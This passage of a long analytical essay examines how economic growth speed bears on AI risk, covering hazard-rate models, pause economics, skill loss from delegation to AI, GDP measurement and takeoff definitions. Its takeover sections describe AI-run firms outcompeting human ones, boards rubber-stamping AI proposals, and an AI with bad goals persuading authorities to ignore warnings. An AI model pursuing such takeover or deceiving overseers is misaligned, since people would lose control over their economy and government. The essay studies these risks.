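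In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, based on the computer industry, growth can explode while workers continue to receive about 63% of all income. Their share of tasks shrinks toward zero, but AI never takes over every task, so the work left to them becomes extremely valuable. With most of the income, workers would have considerable influence as customers and voters. If AI could do every task, that income would go to whoever owned the machines.

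The inference also overlooks people whose work was never needed to keep production going. A factory keeps running while a parliament debates a law about it, unless it needs that law to operate. If the economy sped up, parliament could keep every formal power and still lose influence, because the firms each law was meant to govern would have changed by the time it passed. Fast growth would then cause the loss of influence directly, even if no one had been removed from a decision.

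Very fast growth is alarming, but slow growth is not equally reassuring, because gradual disempowerment does not require faster growth and might not show up in growth statistics. For example, a board that approves every proposal from an AI system within a minute isn't governing the company, but it won't slow the economy down. It would be more informative to ask boards and ministries how often they reject an AI system's proposals and whether the rejections change what happens.

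## Does speed change the outcome or only the date?

If people would lose their influence to AI at any growth rate, faster growth would only make that happen sooner. But if they would keep it in a slow transition and lose it in a fast one, speed would be one cause of the loss.

In the two-type model of competition, AI-run firms end up with nearly all output in the long run, as long as they keep growing faster than human-run firms. The size of their growth advantage affects only when this happens. In practice, though, a takeover that needs 250 years may never finish, because laws and technology are likely to change in the meantime.

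Many such models have the form

rate of change of x = f(x)

where x stands for everything the model tracks, such as the output of each type of firm, the laws in force and people's skills. Multiplying every rate by the same number c turns the solution x(t) into x(ct), so the same events happen in the same order, c times sooner.

Speed changes the outcome only when some rates rise and others do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed things up unevenly, but it isn't obvious whether this would make the outcome better or worse. Faster growth could outpace protective institutions, or it could get the world through a dangerous period before anything went wrong.

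### Risk per year and risk per step

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. How speed affects the total risk depends on the source of the hazard. A state risk builds up the longer the world stays in some condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from making a change, and it need not depend on how long the change takes. The distinction appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

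Suppose a transition lasts three economic doublings. The world faces a state risk of 1% a year throughout, and each doubling also brings a transition risk of 10%:

| One doubling takes | Length of transition | State risk | Transition risk | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | 45% | 27% | 60% |
| 4 years | 12 years | 11% | 27% | 35% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 3% | 27% | 29% |

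Faster growth removes most of the state risk but none of the transition risk, so someone who worries mainly about state risks has a reason to want a fast transition, at least if the world is safer afterwards.

A risk that is constant per year is easy to confuse with one that rises with economic growth, because an observer today would see the same 1% a year in both cases. An asteroid will not arrive sooner because the economy is growing quickly, but accidents in biology laboratories might become more frequent if the number of experiments rose with output. If the hazard rate rose twentyfold along with growth, the risk in the last row would be 45%, the same as in the first.

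### Why a general speed-up lowers state risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually favour faster technological progress. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology here includes both dangerous inventions and protective ones such as vaccines, so δ can rise or fall as A increases.

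Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk. As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes each level exactly once, so one can add up the hazard over levels of technology instead:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). The term 1 / (dA/dt) is the time the world spends at each level of technology. Doubling the speed of progress halves that time and so halves the cumulative risk. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving at the original speed, it has a 71% chance at twice the speed and a 93% chance at ten times the speed.

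Speed affects the outcome here because technology advances faster while the yearly hazard at any given level of technology stays the same.

People living through the speed-up might reasonably think it was making the world more dangerous. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year during one doubling of technology, 1% during the next, and zero after that. If each doubling takes 20 years, the total risk is about 20%. If each takes ten years, the total is about 10%. But the risk over the first 20 years rises from 2% to 10%, because they now include the more dangerous second doubling. In this example the speed-up lowers the risk over humanity's whole future, but someone who cares mostly about the next two decades could reasonably prefer the slower path.

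No path guarantees survival either. If the hazard rate never falls close enough to zero, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually. A temporary speed-up then doesn't change whether it happens, though a permanent one sometimes can. Permanent stagnation is fatal in this model because even a small constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe, though that can take a long time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving takes almost 700 years to fall to half.

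### When protection keeps its own pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which it does not:

hazard rate = A × x, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Technology makes the world more dangerous as A grows, while policies and protective tools make it safer as x shrinks. These protections improve with calendar time, regardless of technological progress. Multiplying A by x gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k−2). The cumulative risk is 1 / (1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more.

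At k = 0.5 the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. At k = 0.9 the chance of survival is about one in 22,000, and from k = 1 upwards it is zero. At k = 1.5 catastrophe is certain because the hazard rate falls too slowly, even though it falls every year and the world would seem to be getting steadily safer.

The same formulas also show the difference between speeding up everything and speeding up technology alone. Starting from k = 0.5, let technology reach each level in half the time:

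| | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 2 | 14% |
| Technology and protection both twice as fast | 1 | 37% |
| Only technology twice as fast | 2.57 | 8% |

Technology follows the same path in the last two rows. Whether the speed-up helps depends entirely on whether protection keeps up with it.

Protection from laws, treaties and experienced officials plausibly improves with calendar time. Protective technology is a less clear case, because AI could help develop vaccines or find flaws in software. The counterexample is therefore a good reason to check what protects people before applying the simple result to AI, but it doesn't show that faster growth would be harmful overall.

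### Can a richer society buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model replaces the fixed timetable for protection with a planner who chooses how much to protect people. Here A is the most that society could consume, and x, between 0 and 1, is the fraction it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or paying for pandemic detection, for example. The hazard rate is

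hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

where β is greater than both α and 1. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society spends the whole gain on safety, A doubles, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half.

At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

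The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Humanity can survive forever only if γ is greater than 1, as many economists estimate it is. In that case, faster growth lowers total risk because the world spends less time at each level of technology. It may also make the planner more careful in advance, because there is a better future to protect.

The benefit can be modest. In the simulation, γ is 1.5, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

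The planner also has no response time, because policy adjusts the moment technology changes. One can see how much this matters by making the policy four years out of date. Late in the simulation, x falls in proportion to A^(−0.6), so each doubling of technology that policy has missed multiplies the hazard rate by 2.3. Faster growth makes policy more doublings out of date but also makes each doubling shorter:

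| Technology doubles every | Doublings policy has missed | Hazard rate, compared with up-to-date policy | Risk per doubling, compared with 20-year doublings and up-to-date policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 years | 1 | 2.3 times | 0.46 times |
| 1 year | 4 | 28 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 8 | 776 times | 19 times |

Speeding up from 20-year doublings to four-year doublings still makes the world safer, even with a slow legislature. Once the doubling time falls below about 3.3 years, further acceleration raises the risk, and at one doubling a year the world is slightly worse off than it was at the start. These figures depend on the assumption that legislators always respond to the technology of four years ago. If they could anticipate new technology and legislate early, much of the effect would disappear.

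Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also find a safest speed in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, concluding that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, argues from this that slowing down is almost always a mistake. This doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be high by today's standards and still be lower than the rate AI might produce.

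The planner also has no rivals. In a forum discussion of a 2019 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries may fund dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. This is a serious problem for the claim that wealth brings safety, because the planner becomes careful only by valuing consumption less as it gets richer. A government that expects to lose a war cannot trade consumption for safety in this way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse their result. They think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting, but a prolonged arms race could be that kind of failure.

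### Many experiments at once

The 10% risk per doubling in the first table did not depend on speed. That would be right if each new technology were like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, where pulling sooner does not make the gun more likely to fire. Jones has used this analogy in his models of dangerous research.

But running many dangerous experiments at once could be worse than running them one after another, because people cannot learn from the first before starting the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Since faster progress also shortens the time people are exposed to the hazard, the total risk is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is less than 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is greater than 1.

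The effect of speeding up from 20-year doublings to one-year doublings depends heavily on ζ. The 27% risk over three doublings falls to 7% if ζ is 0.5 and rises to 76% if ζ is 1.5. Nobody has good evidence about which value applies to AI.

A careful planner would make faster progress safer than these figures suggest, but this is partly because the model assumes that the same safety spending protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, since the same monitoring covers any number of laboratories, but safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Tests of AI systems are probably somewhere in between, because a good method can work on many systems but someone has to run it on each one and study the results.

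### Bostrom's lever

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down large-scale human development while daily human affairs keep their usual pace. Speeding development up would bring new technologies and major political changes more quickly, but people would still take just as long to grow up, hold a conversation or learn a job. More generations would pass between one era and the next if the lever slowed development down.

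Bostrom thinks state risks favour faster development, provided that humanity can expect to reach a safer condition. But when he wrote, he thought the state risk was low enough that freezing technology for a decade would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Ten more years of preparation might matter much more, by reducing the risk from later steps. He concluded that the speed of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when it takes the most dangerous steps.

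At a state risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. If the next major step carries a 10% risk, the delay lowers total risk only if ten years of preparation reduce that 10% to below about 9%. At a state risk of 1% a year, preparation would have to cut the 10% almost to zero.

How much people can prepare in ten years depends on what kind of preparation is needed. Bostrom expected controlling superintelligent AI to require foresight and theoretical insight more than accumulated experience, so cleverer people might prepare well in less time. His view was more plausible in 2014 than it is today, because researchers can now learn a great deal by testing and deploying real AI systems.

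Some of that learning takes calendar time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by expanding the use of a technology from learning by waiting. Some side effects become visible only after enough time, however widely the technology is used. In their model, expansion is irreversible and a company may care less than society about the harm. Under those assumptions, a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and changing the cap as evidence arrives.

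A pause in AI development pulls Bostrom's lever on one kind of research and leaves another running. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from every later system. During a pause, the laboratory stops taking new steps, but the AI systems it has already built still pose a state risk. The value of one more month is roughly

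cumulative hazard avoided = (safety knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still for the month

If the laboratory learns nothing during the pause, only the last term remains and waiting makes things worse. The same happens if capability research and safety research slow down by the same proportion. The laboratory then reaches each level of capability with the same safety knowledge as before, but spends longer at each one.

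In Gan's main scenario, going from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Pausing for a year at the start, and using the computing power for capability research on safety research instead, cuts the risk to 15%. Pausing late is much less useful. From about month 16, waiting another month does more harm than good if safety research stays at its usual level. By then the current system is already dangerous, and few risky steps remain to prepare for.

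These figures are weak evidence of the actual size of the risk. Gan takes the 75%, and a judgment about how far regulation could reduce it, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them to work out how productive safety research must be. Nobody has measured that productivity. The argument's structure is more useful than its numbers: a pause helps by making safety knowledge grow faster relative to capability, so slowing everything down equally would not help.

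### Can relative speeds choose between two end states?

In the models so far, speed changes the probability of a catastrophe. It can also determine which of two stable conditions people end up in, without any catastrophe. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who can do tasks alone or delegate them to AI. The person's skill is s, the AI's skill is a, and the person delegates a fraction p of the tasks. All three lie between 0 and 1:

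rate of change of skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

rate of change of delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves and forget through lack of practice, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, they delegate more when the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and less when its errors are larger. The number κ measures how quickly they change their habits compared with how quickly they learn. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1.

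If a person always delegates the same fraction of tasks, their skill settles at one level, which is 0.54 when Δ = 2 and the fraction is 30%. But if delegation responds to performance, there are two stable end states, one where the person is fully skilled and delegates nothing, and one where they have no skill left and delegate everything. Delegating a little more means less practice, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so the person delegates even more.

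A balance point lies between the two, where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI. It is unstable, so a small push in either direction leads away from it. A curve through this point divides the starting positions. People who start above the curve delegate too much for their level of skill and end up with none, while people who start below it recover.

Multiplying both equations by twenty would leave the curve where it is. Everyone would reach the same end state twenty times sooner. Changing κ alone moves the curve, so the relative speed of learning and delegating can decide which end state a person reaches. Solving the equations for an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2 gives these results:

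| Starting position | Habits change slowly (κ = 0.3) | Habits change quickly (κ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.4, delegates 30% | Full skill, no delegation | No skill, full delegation |
| Skill 0.6, delegates 40% | No skill, full delegation | Full skill, no delegation |

The person in the first row starts out slightly worse than the AI. If their habits change slowly, practice has time to lift their skill above the AI's before they delegate much more, but if their habits change quickly, they hand over the tasks they needed to practise on. The person in the second row starts out better than the AI but delegates too much to stay better. Changing habits quickly helps this person, who notices the AI's larger errors and takes work back before losing the lead. Faster changes in delegation are therefore not always harmful in this model. For people who start far from the dividing curve, both speeds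 lead to the same end state.

In a fast economy, competition might push people to change their habits quickly while they still learned at a human pace. That would hurt people who are less skilled than the AI and help those who are more skilled, but that more skilled group would shrink as AI improved. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable AI lowers the dividing curve, so people can delegate less before they reach the unskilled state.

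The model is too simple to predict what would happen to a real profession. Huang and Vishnoi chose equations they could analyse and did not fit them to records of how people learn. But they cite experiments in which people did better work with AI and then did worse on their own, which fits the basic mechanism. Sahoo feared the same mechanism in parliaments, although a parliament can write rules about what it delegates and can recruit new members, and the equations include neither.

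A more serious limitation is that the AI never reaches perfect skill, while a person who keeps practising can get arbitrarily close to it. This is already unrealistic for some kinds of work. If the AI were perfect, anyone who initially delegated even a little would eventually lose all their skill, and the relative speeds would affect only the date. A fixed limit on delegation would still preserve some skill, because the AI's skill does not appear in the first equation. Someone who did 70% of the tasks unaided would keep a skill of 0.54 however good the AI became, but would do those tasks worse than the AI could.

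## Is economic output the right thing to count?

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person can lose all their skill to AI while the economy grows no faster than before. A count of economic doublings would not show that loss. Since 2018, when Christiano used doublings of world output to define a slow AI takeoff, researchers have argued about how much such a count leaves out.

### Four years before one year

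Under Christiano's definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, more than five times today's rate.

Christiano's slow takeoff isn't slow by the older standard of Bostrom, who used the word for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and called one lasting months or years moderate. Christiano's definition depends on how abruptly growth speeds up. If growth accelerates smoothly, so that each doubling takes the same fraction of the time of the one before, the takeoff counts as slow when that fraction is at least a quarter. An economy whose doublings took 16 years, then four, then one would only just qualify. The definition reflects Christiano's expectation that very powerful AI will transform the economy some years before incredibly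 powerful AI exists, so the world will already have changed visibly when people meet the most dangerous systems.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI's output starts tiny and grows much faster than everything else, it might hardly affect total output until AI is about to transform the world. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can do anything people can, total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI and human output are equal, because a total of two units (one from each) becomes four a year later (three from AI and one from humans). Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year,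 the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was about an eighth of human output, and the total would not have doubled in the four years before.

Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year. He expected this growth to slow, partly because capital would grow more slowly than AI labour. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He also thought some reasonable ways of measuring output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mostly on how one values AI research relative to other work.

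### Losing control before growth speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, makes a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this to be a drawn-out period rather than a single day. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different capabilities and follow after different delays.

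To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political power might take much less. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it worth the money. Kokotajlo also imagines rival powers hoarding their best AI instead of selling it, and AI persuasion damaging public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI causes. An AI system with bad goals might only need to convince the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who warn about it.

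If the point of no return came five years from now and the economy grew at 3.5% a year until then, it would be a quarter of a doubling away. Someone expecting the transition to last two or three doublings would think the transition had barely begun by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, has said he mainly expects an extreme version of this scenario, with growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds.

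Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until about 1850. In the estimates he quotes, world output grew 1.7-fold between 1500 and 1700, which is 0.77 doublings. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, which is less than a hundredth of a doubling at the growth rate of the time.

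A commenter on the post disputed the timing. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by the standards of earlier history, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. The commenter suggested that, on a modern timescale, this would be like American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, which people would surely notice. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. But the objection is about whether growth gave any warning. The number of doublings was still low, since even the British population only slightly more than doubled while Europeans took over much of the world.

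According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return, because companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier products and deploy them before substantially better AI arrives. The evidence from businesses in 2026 is mixed, since firms have adopted AI quickly but few report much effect on their results.

Kokotajlo seems right that growth is a poor warning sign, since anyone who waits for output to accelerate before acting might wait too long. His argument is a weaker objection to measuring economic competition in doublings. A coup doesn't happen because one kind of firm outgrows another, so we never had a reason to expect it to take a certain number of doublings.

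### Which prices?

Even for competition, the number of doublings depends on how statisticians add up output. They can't add tonnes of steel to haircuts, so they value each at its price. This causes trouble when some prices collapse.

Suppose people spend half their income on goods that AI makes much cheaper, and half on things whose prices barely change, such as land and live music. If they always buy the two in the same proportions, a tenfold fall in the first group's prices lets them buy 1.8 times as much of everything, and a 10,000-fold fall lets them buy 2.0 times as much. Because of the weak-link problem, output grows by 0.9 doublings in the first case and 1.0 in the second, even though AI is a thousand times more productive in the second case than in the first.

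Now suppose people keep spending half their income on the cheaper goods, and therefore buy 10 or 10,000 times as many of them. The growth in output then depends on whose prices the statisticians use:

| Method | Half the goods become 10 times cheaper | Half the goods become 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 5.5-fold (2.5 doublings) | 5,000-fold (12.3 doublings) |
| New prices | 1.8-fold (0.9 doublings) | 2-fold (1 doubling) |
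| Chaining | 3.2-fold (1.7 doublings) | 100-fold (6.6 doublings) |

The goods in each column are identical. Chaining means updating the prices every year and multiplying the yearly growth rates together. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted it in 1996, when computer prices were falling so fast that the choice of base year greatly affected measured growth.

Chaining is the most sensible of the three, but it does not remove the problem. People usually spend a smaller share of their income on things that become extremely cheap, which pushes the chained figure down towards the one at new prices. So an economy could go through a huge technological change while its official output only about doubles.

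### Free services, better products and machines building machines

GDP counts what buyers pay. If a free AI adviser replaces an accountant who charged $200, measured output falls by $200, although the customer has the same advice and more money. Including estimates of the value of free email and social media doesn't seem to change past growth rates much. Free AI could matter more because it can replace many services that people now pay for.

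Products also improve, and statisticians try to count an improvement as extra output. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, shows how difficult this is for AI. It estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of a comparable answer fell by about 94% a year.

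After allowing for these improvements and for slower gains in training efficiency, Korinek and McKelvey find that AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year. The American AI sector doubled about every nine months in dollars, but in under three months in quality-adjusted output. Official statisticians consider even a 20–30% annual fall in quality-adjusted prices unusual. The faster figure is uncertain, though, because it relies on benchmark scores, and nobody knows how closely these match economic value. For example, a model that scores better on difficult mathematics may be no better at writing a routine email.

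GDP also leaves out most AI output. A bank that pays for AI to answer its customers' questions is buying an intermediate good, so GDP counts only the services that the bank sells to those customers. Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP", which treats AI as an economy that trades with the human one. Electricity counts as an import, for instance, and training a model counts as investment. By this measure, the AI economy grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025.

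Conversely, GDP can rise without anyone consuming more, because it includes investment. Suppose people consume 75 units of output and firms invest 25. If AI-run firms raise investment to 125 units by building chip factories and power stations for more AI-run firms, total output doubles from 100 to 200 while consumption stays at 75. That doubling is useless as a measure of how well people are doing, but it is the right thing to count for competition, because AI-run firms would use the factories and power stations to outgrow everyone else.

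### The clocks in late 2026

AI's recent progress looks very different depending on what one counts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, mostly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

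That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months. By the IMF's figures, world output grew by roughly 5.5% over the same period, or 0.08 doublings.

The hardware is growing at its own pace. The research group Epoch AI tracks how much AI work the world's chips could do. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Putting everything on a yearly basis gives:

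| What it counts | Growth in a year | Doublings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2025 and 2026 | 3.1–3.5% | 0.04–0.05 |
| US spending on AI computing, 2025 | 2.4-fold | 1.3 |
| Raw AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 2.2 |
| METR time horizon | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| Quality-adjusted US AI output, 2025 | over 21-fold | over 4.4 |

The last of these is doubling roughly a hundred times as often as the first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding-agent work OpenAI's own researchers use has grown even faster, recently doubling about every month.

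A time horizon measures how hard a task AI can do, and nobody knows how much economic value another doubling adds. We therefore can't conclude that the AI clocks show the real speed of the transition and that world output is lagging. Going from 16 hours to 32 changes little in a job made up mostly of tasks that take under an hour, and it may not be enough for a job that depends on judging a year-long project.

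The type of task matters too. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

There is a similar gap between benchmarks and everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, but would progress at the same rate. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that task lengths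 in real work are doubling more slowly than METR's trend.

The doubling time of AI time horizons on METR's own tasks looks robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

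Capacity to run agents measures supply, and some of that capacity may not be put to useful work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Those agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers. Li and Bye point out that their estimate does not cover whether firms will have that much work for them.

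None of the clocks in the table measures selection, which depends on how much faster AI-run firms grow than human-run ones. Human-run firms can buy the same models, so better AI speeds up a takeover only to the extent that AI-run firms use it better. Slow growth in world output is also poor evidence that selection is slow. If AI-run firms produced 0.001% of world output today and grew tenfold a year, they would add less than 0.01% to the total in the first year, which is too little for economists to notice. After four years, they would produce about a tenth of world output.

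### Measuring shares directly

One could avoid the problem by counting doublings of the ratio of AI-run to human-run output. In the two-type model, this ratio grows at a rate equal to the growth advantage, so its doublings measure selection directly. AI's share of the economy always takes 6.3 of these doublings to go from 10% to 90%, even in a depression, when counting economic doublings makes no sense. The Census Bureau's 2026 figures imply that the ratio of AI users to non-users among large American firms was doubling about once a year, though that ratio measures adoption rather than who runs the firms.

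To measure AI-run output, a statistical agency would have to survey firms regularly about who makes their main decisions. Prices would again be a problem, because AI could do most of the production and still account for a negligible share of spending. In the example where people buy everything in fixed proportions, firms whose goods became 10,000 times cheaper would produce twice as much, but their share of spending would fall from 50% to 0.01%.

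AI's share of decisions would not depend on prices, but someone would have to judge how much each decision matters. A purchasing system might place a million orders in the same year that the board approves one merger. The data would have to come from company and government records showing who proposed each decision, who approved it and who could have stopped it. Many organisations have such records, but few would want to publish them.

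Turnover among leading firms is much easier to measure. Lists of the largest companies by sales already exist for many countries, and one could count how many companies drop off each year. If turnover rose with growth, that would be good evidence that competition had sped up. But a company could hand every important decision to AI and keep its place on the list, so this measure can detect only one firm displacing another. Mergers also remove companies from the list without their being outcompeted.

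Kokotajlo thinks share prices of AI companies are a much better indicator than world output, though not a great one. Share prices depend on expected profits, so they could rise years before output does, and they are published daily. But they also depend on interest rates and fashion, and they don't show whether people keep control of the companies.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes counting the useful safety work that people can finish during the takeoff. If AI tools made every researcher 100 times as effective, they could do almost two years of today's work in a week. Unlike the other measures, this one counts what people need the time for. It would require a way to compare the value of different research results, which researchers don't have. The amount of useful work would also be easy to overestimate, since 100 times as many papers would not mean 100 times as much progress.

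### Political time and random drift

Baumann's political time comes closest to measuring what people fear losing, but it needs data on several kinds of power. One could track how often laws match what most voters want, how much government revenue comes from taxes on wages, who controls large budgets and weapons, and how often officials overrule AI systems. Someone would then have to combine these into one number and work out how much it changes in an average year today. The result would depend on how each measure is weighted, and people would choose the weights partly for political reasons.

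Even if someone solved this, Baumann's point about random drift would still make the results hard to interpret. Drift grows only with the square root of time, so sixteen years of it typically move power four times as far as one year does, while sixteen years of steady change in one direction move it sixteen times as far. Adding up the size of each year's change would give the same total in both cases, so a good measure of political time would also have to record the direction.

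Competition with AI would steadily reduce people's share of power, but random drift could hide the trend. Suppose that share typically moves five percentage points a year at random, and competition also takes away one point a year. After one year the trend would be invisible. It would match the typical accumulated drift only after 25 years, when competition had taken away 25 points.

If competition became ten times faster and the drift stayed the same, the trend would match the drift after three months, when people had lost 2.5 points. A fast loss would then be easier to notice early than a slow one. But if the drift also ran ten times faster, the trend would again stay hidden until people had lost 25 points, which would take two and a half years instead of 25.

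## Which clock should a given decision use?

When Christiano published his definition of slow takeoff in 2018, a reader commented that people were arguing about several questions at once. Two of them were how far ahead one AI project has to be to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and how long people have to solve the hard problems of alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). The reader wanted each question answered in both calendar time and economic doublings. Someone could expect alignment researchers to have very few years but several doublings.

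Christiano agreed, but replied that the alignment question is a family of questions about how much time will pass between some event and the point by which people must finish some task to avert disaster. He would also have contrasted calendar time with subjective time, the time experienced by whoever does the work. The two are the same for a human researcher but very different for an AI that thinks fifty times faster.

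His reply suggests a method for choosing a clock. Name the starting event, the deadline and the task, then ask what drives each of them. If the deadline and the task both speed up with the economy, it makes no difference which clock one uses. If only the deadline does, the two have to be converted into the same unit, which will usually be calendar time:

spare time = (doublings before the deadline × doubling time) − calendar time the task needs

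Suppose AI-run firms will dominate a country's economy after three more doublings, and the country needs four years to set up a public fund that owns part of them. If each doubling takes 20 years, the country has 56 years to spare. If each takes four years, it has eight. If each takes one year, the country finishes setting up the fund a year too late.

The number of economic doublings is irrelevant to some deadlines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause. At recent growth rates, that period is at most a twentieth of a doubling.

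### Careers and pensions

Personal plans depend mostly on the calendar. For a student choosing a course, the starting event is enrolment, the task is training, and the deadline is when employers stop paying for the skill. The student needs to know whether that deadline will fall before or after graduation.

Forecasts of such dates vary a lot. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models when AI will outperform top experts, a level at which it could automate nearly all white-collar work. The model gives June 2027 if AI's judgment about which research results hold up in real use improves as quickly as its other research judgment, and February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast. A two-year course starting in January 2027 would finish 19 months after the earlier date, or one month before the later one.

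Employers may also take years to use what AI can do. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to match humans soon but to transform the physical world slowly. Cotra measures the speed of that transformation with two clocks, counting how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, will happen in each calendar year. A student has more reason to care about when employers adopt AI than about when it first becomes capable, though an employer may stop hiring juniors before AI can replace anyone.

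A thirty-year retirement means thirty years of meals and heating bills, however quickly the economy grows. Growth matters more for things in limited supply. A pension that keeps up with inflation will still buy the same food, but after ten doublings its share of total output will be about a thousandth of what it was. A pensioner who wants to buy a house by the sea may then be bidding against much richer people.

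### Review dates and triggers

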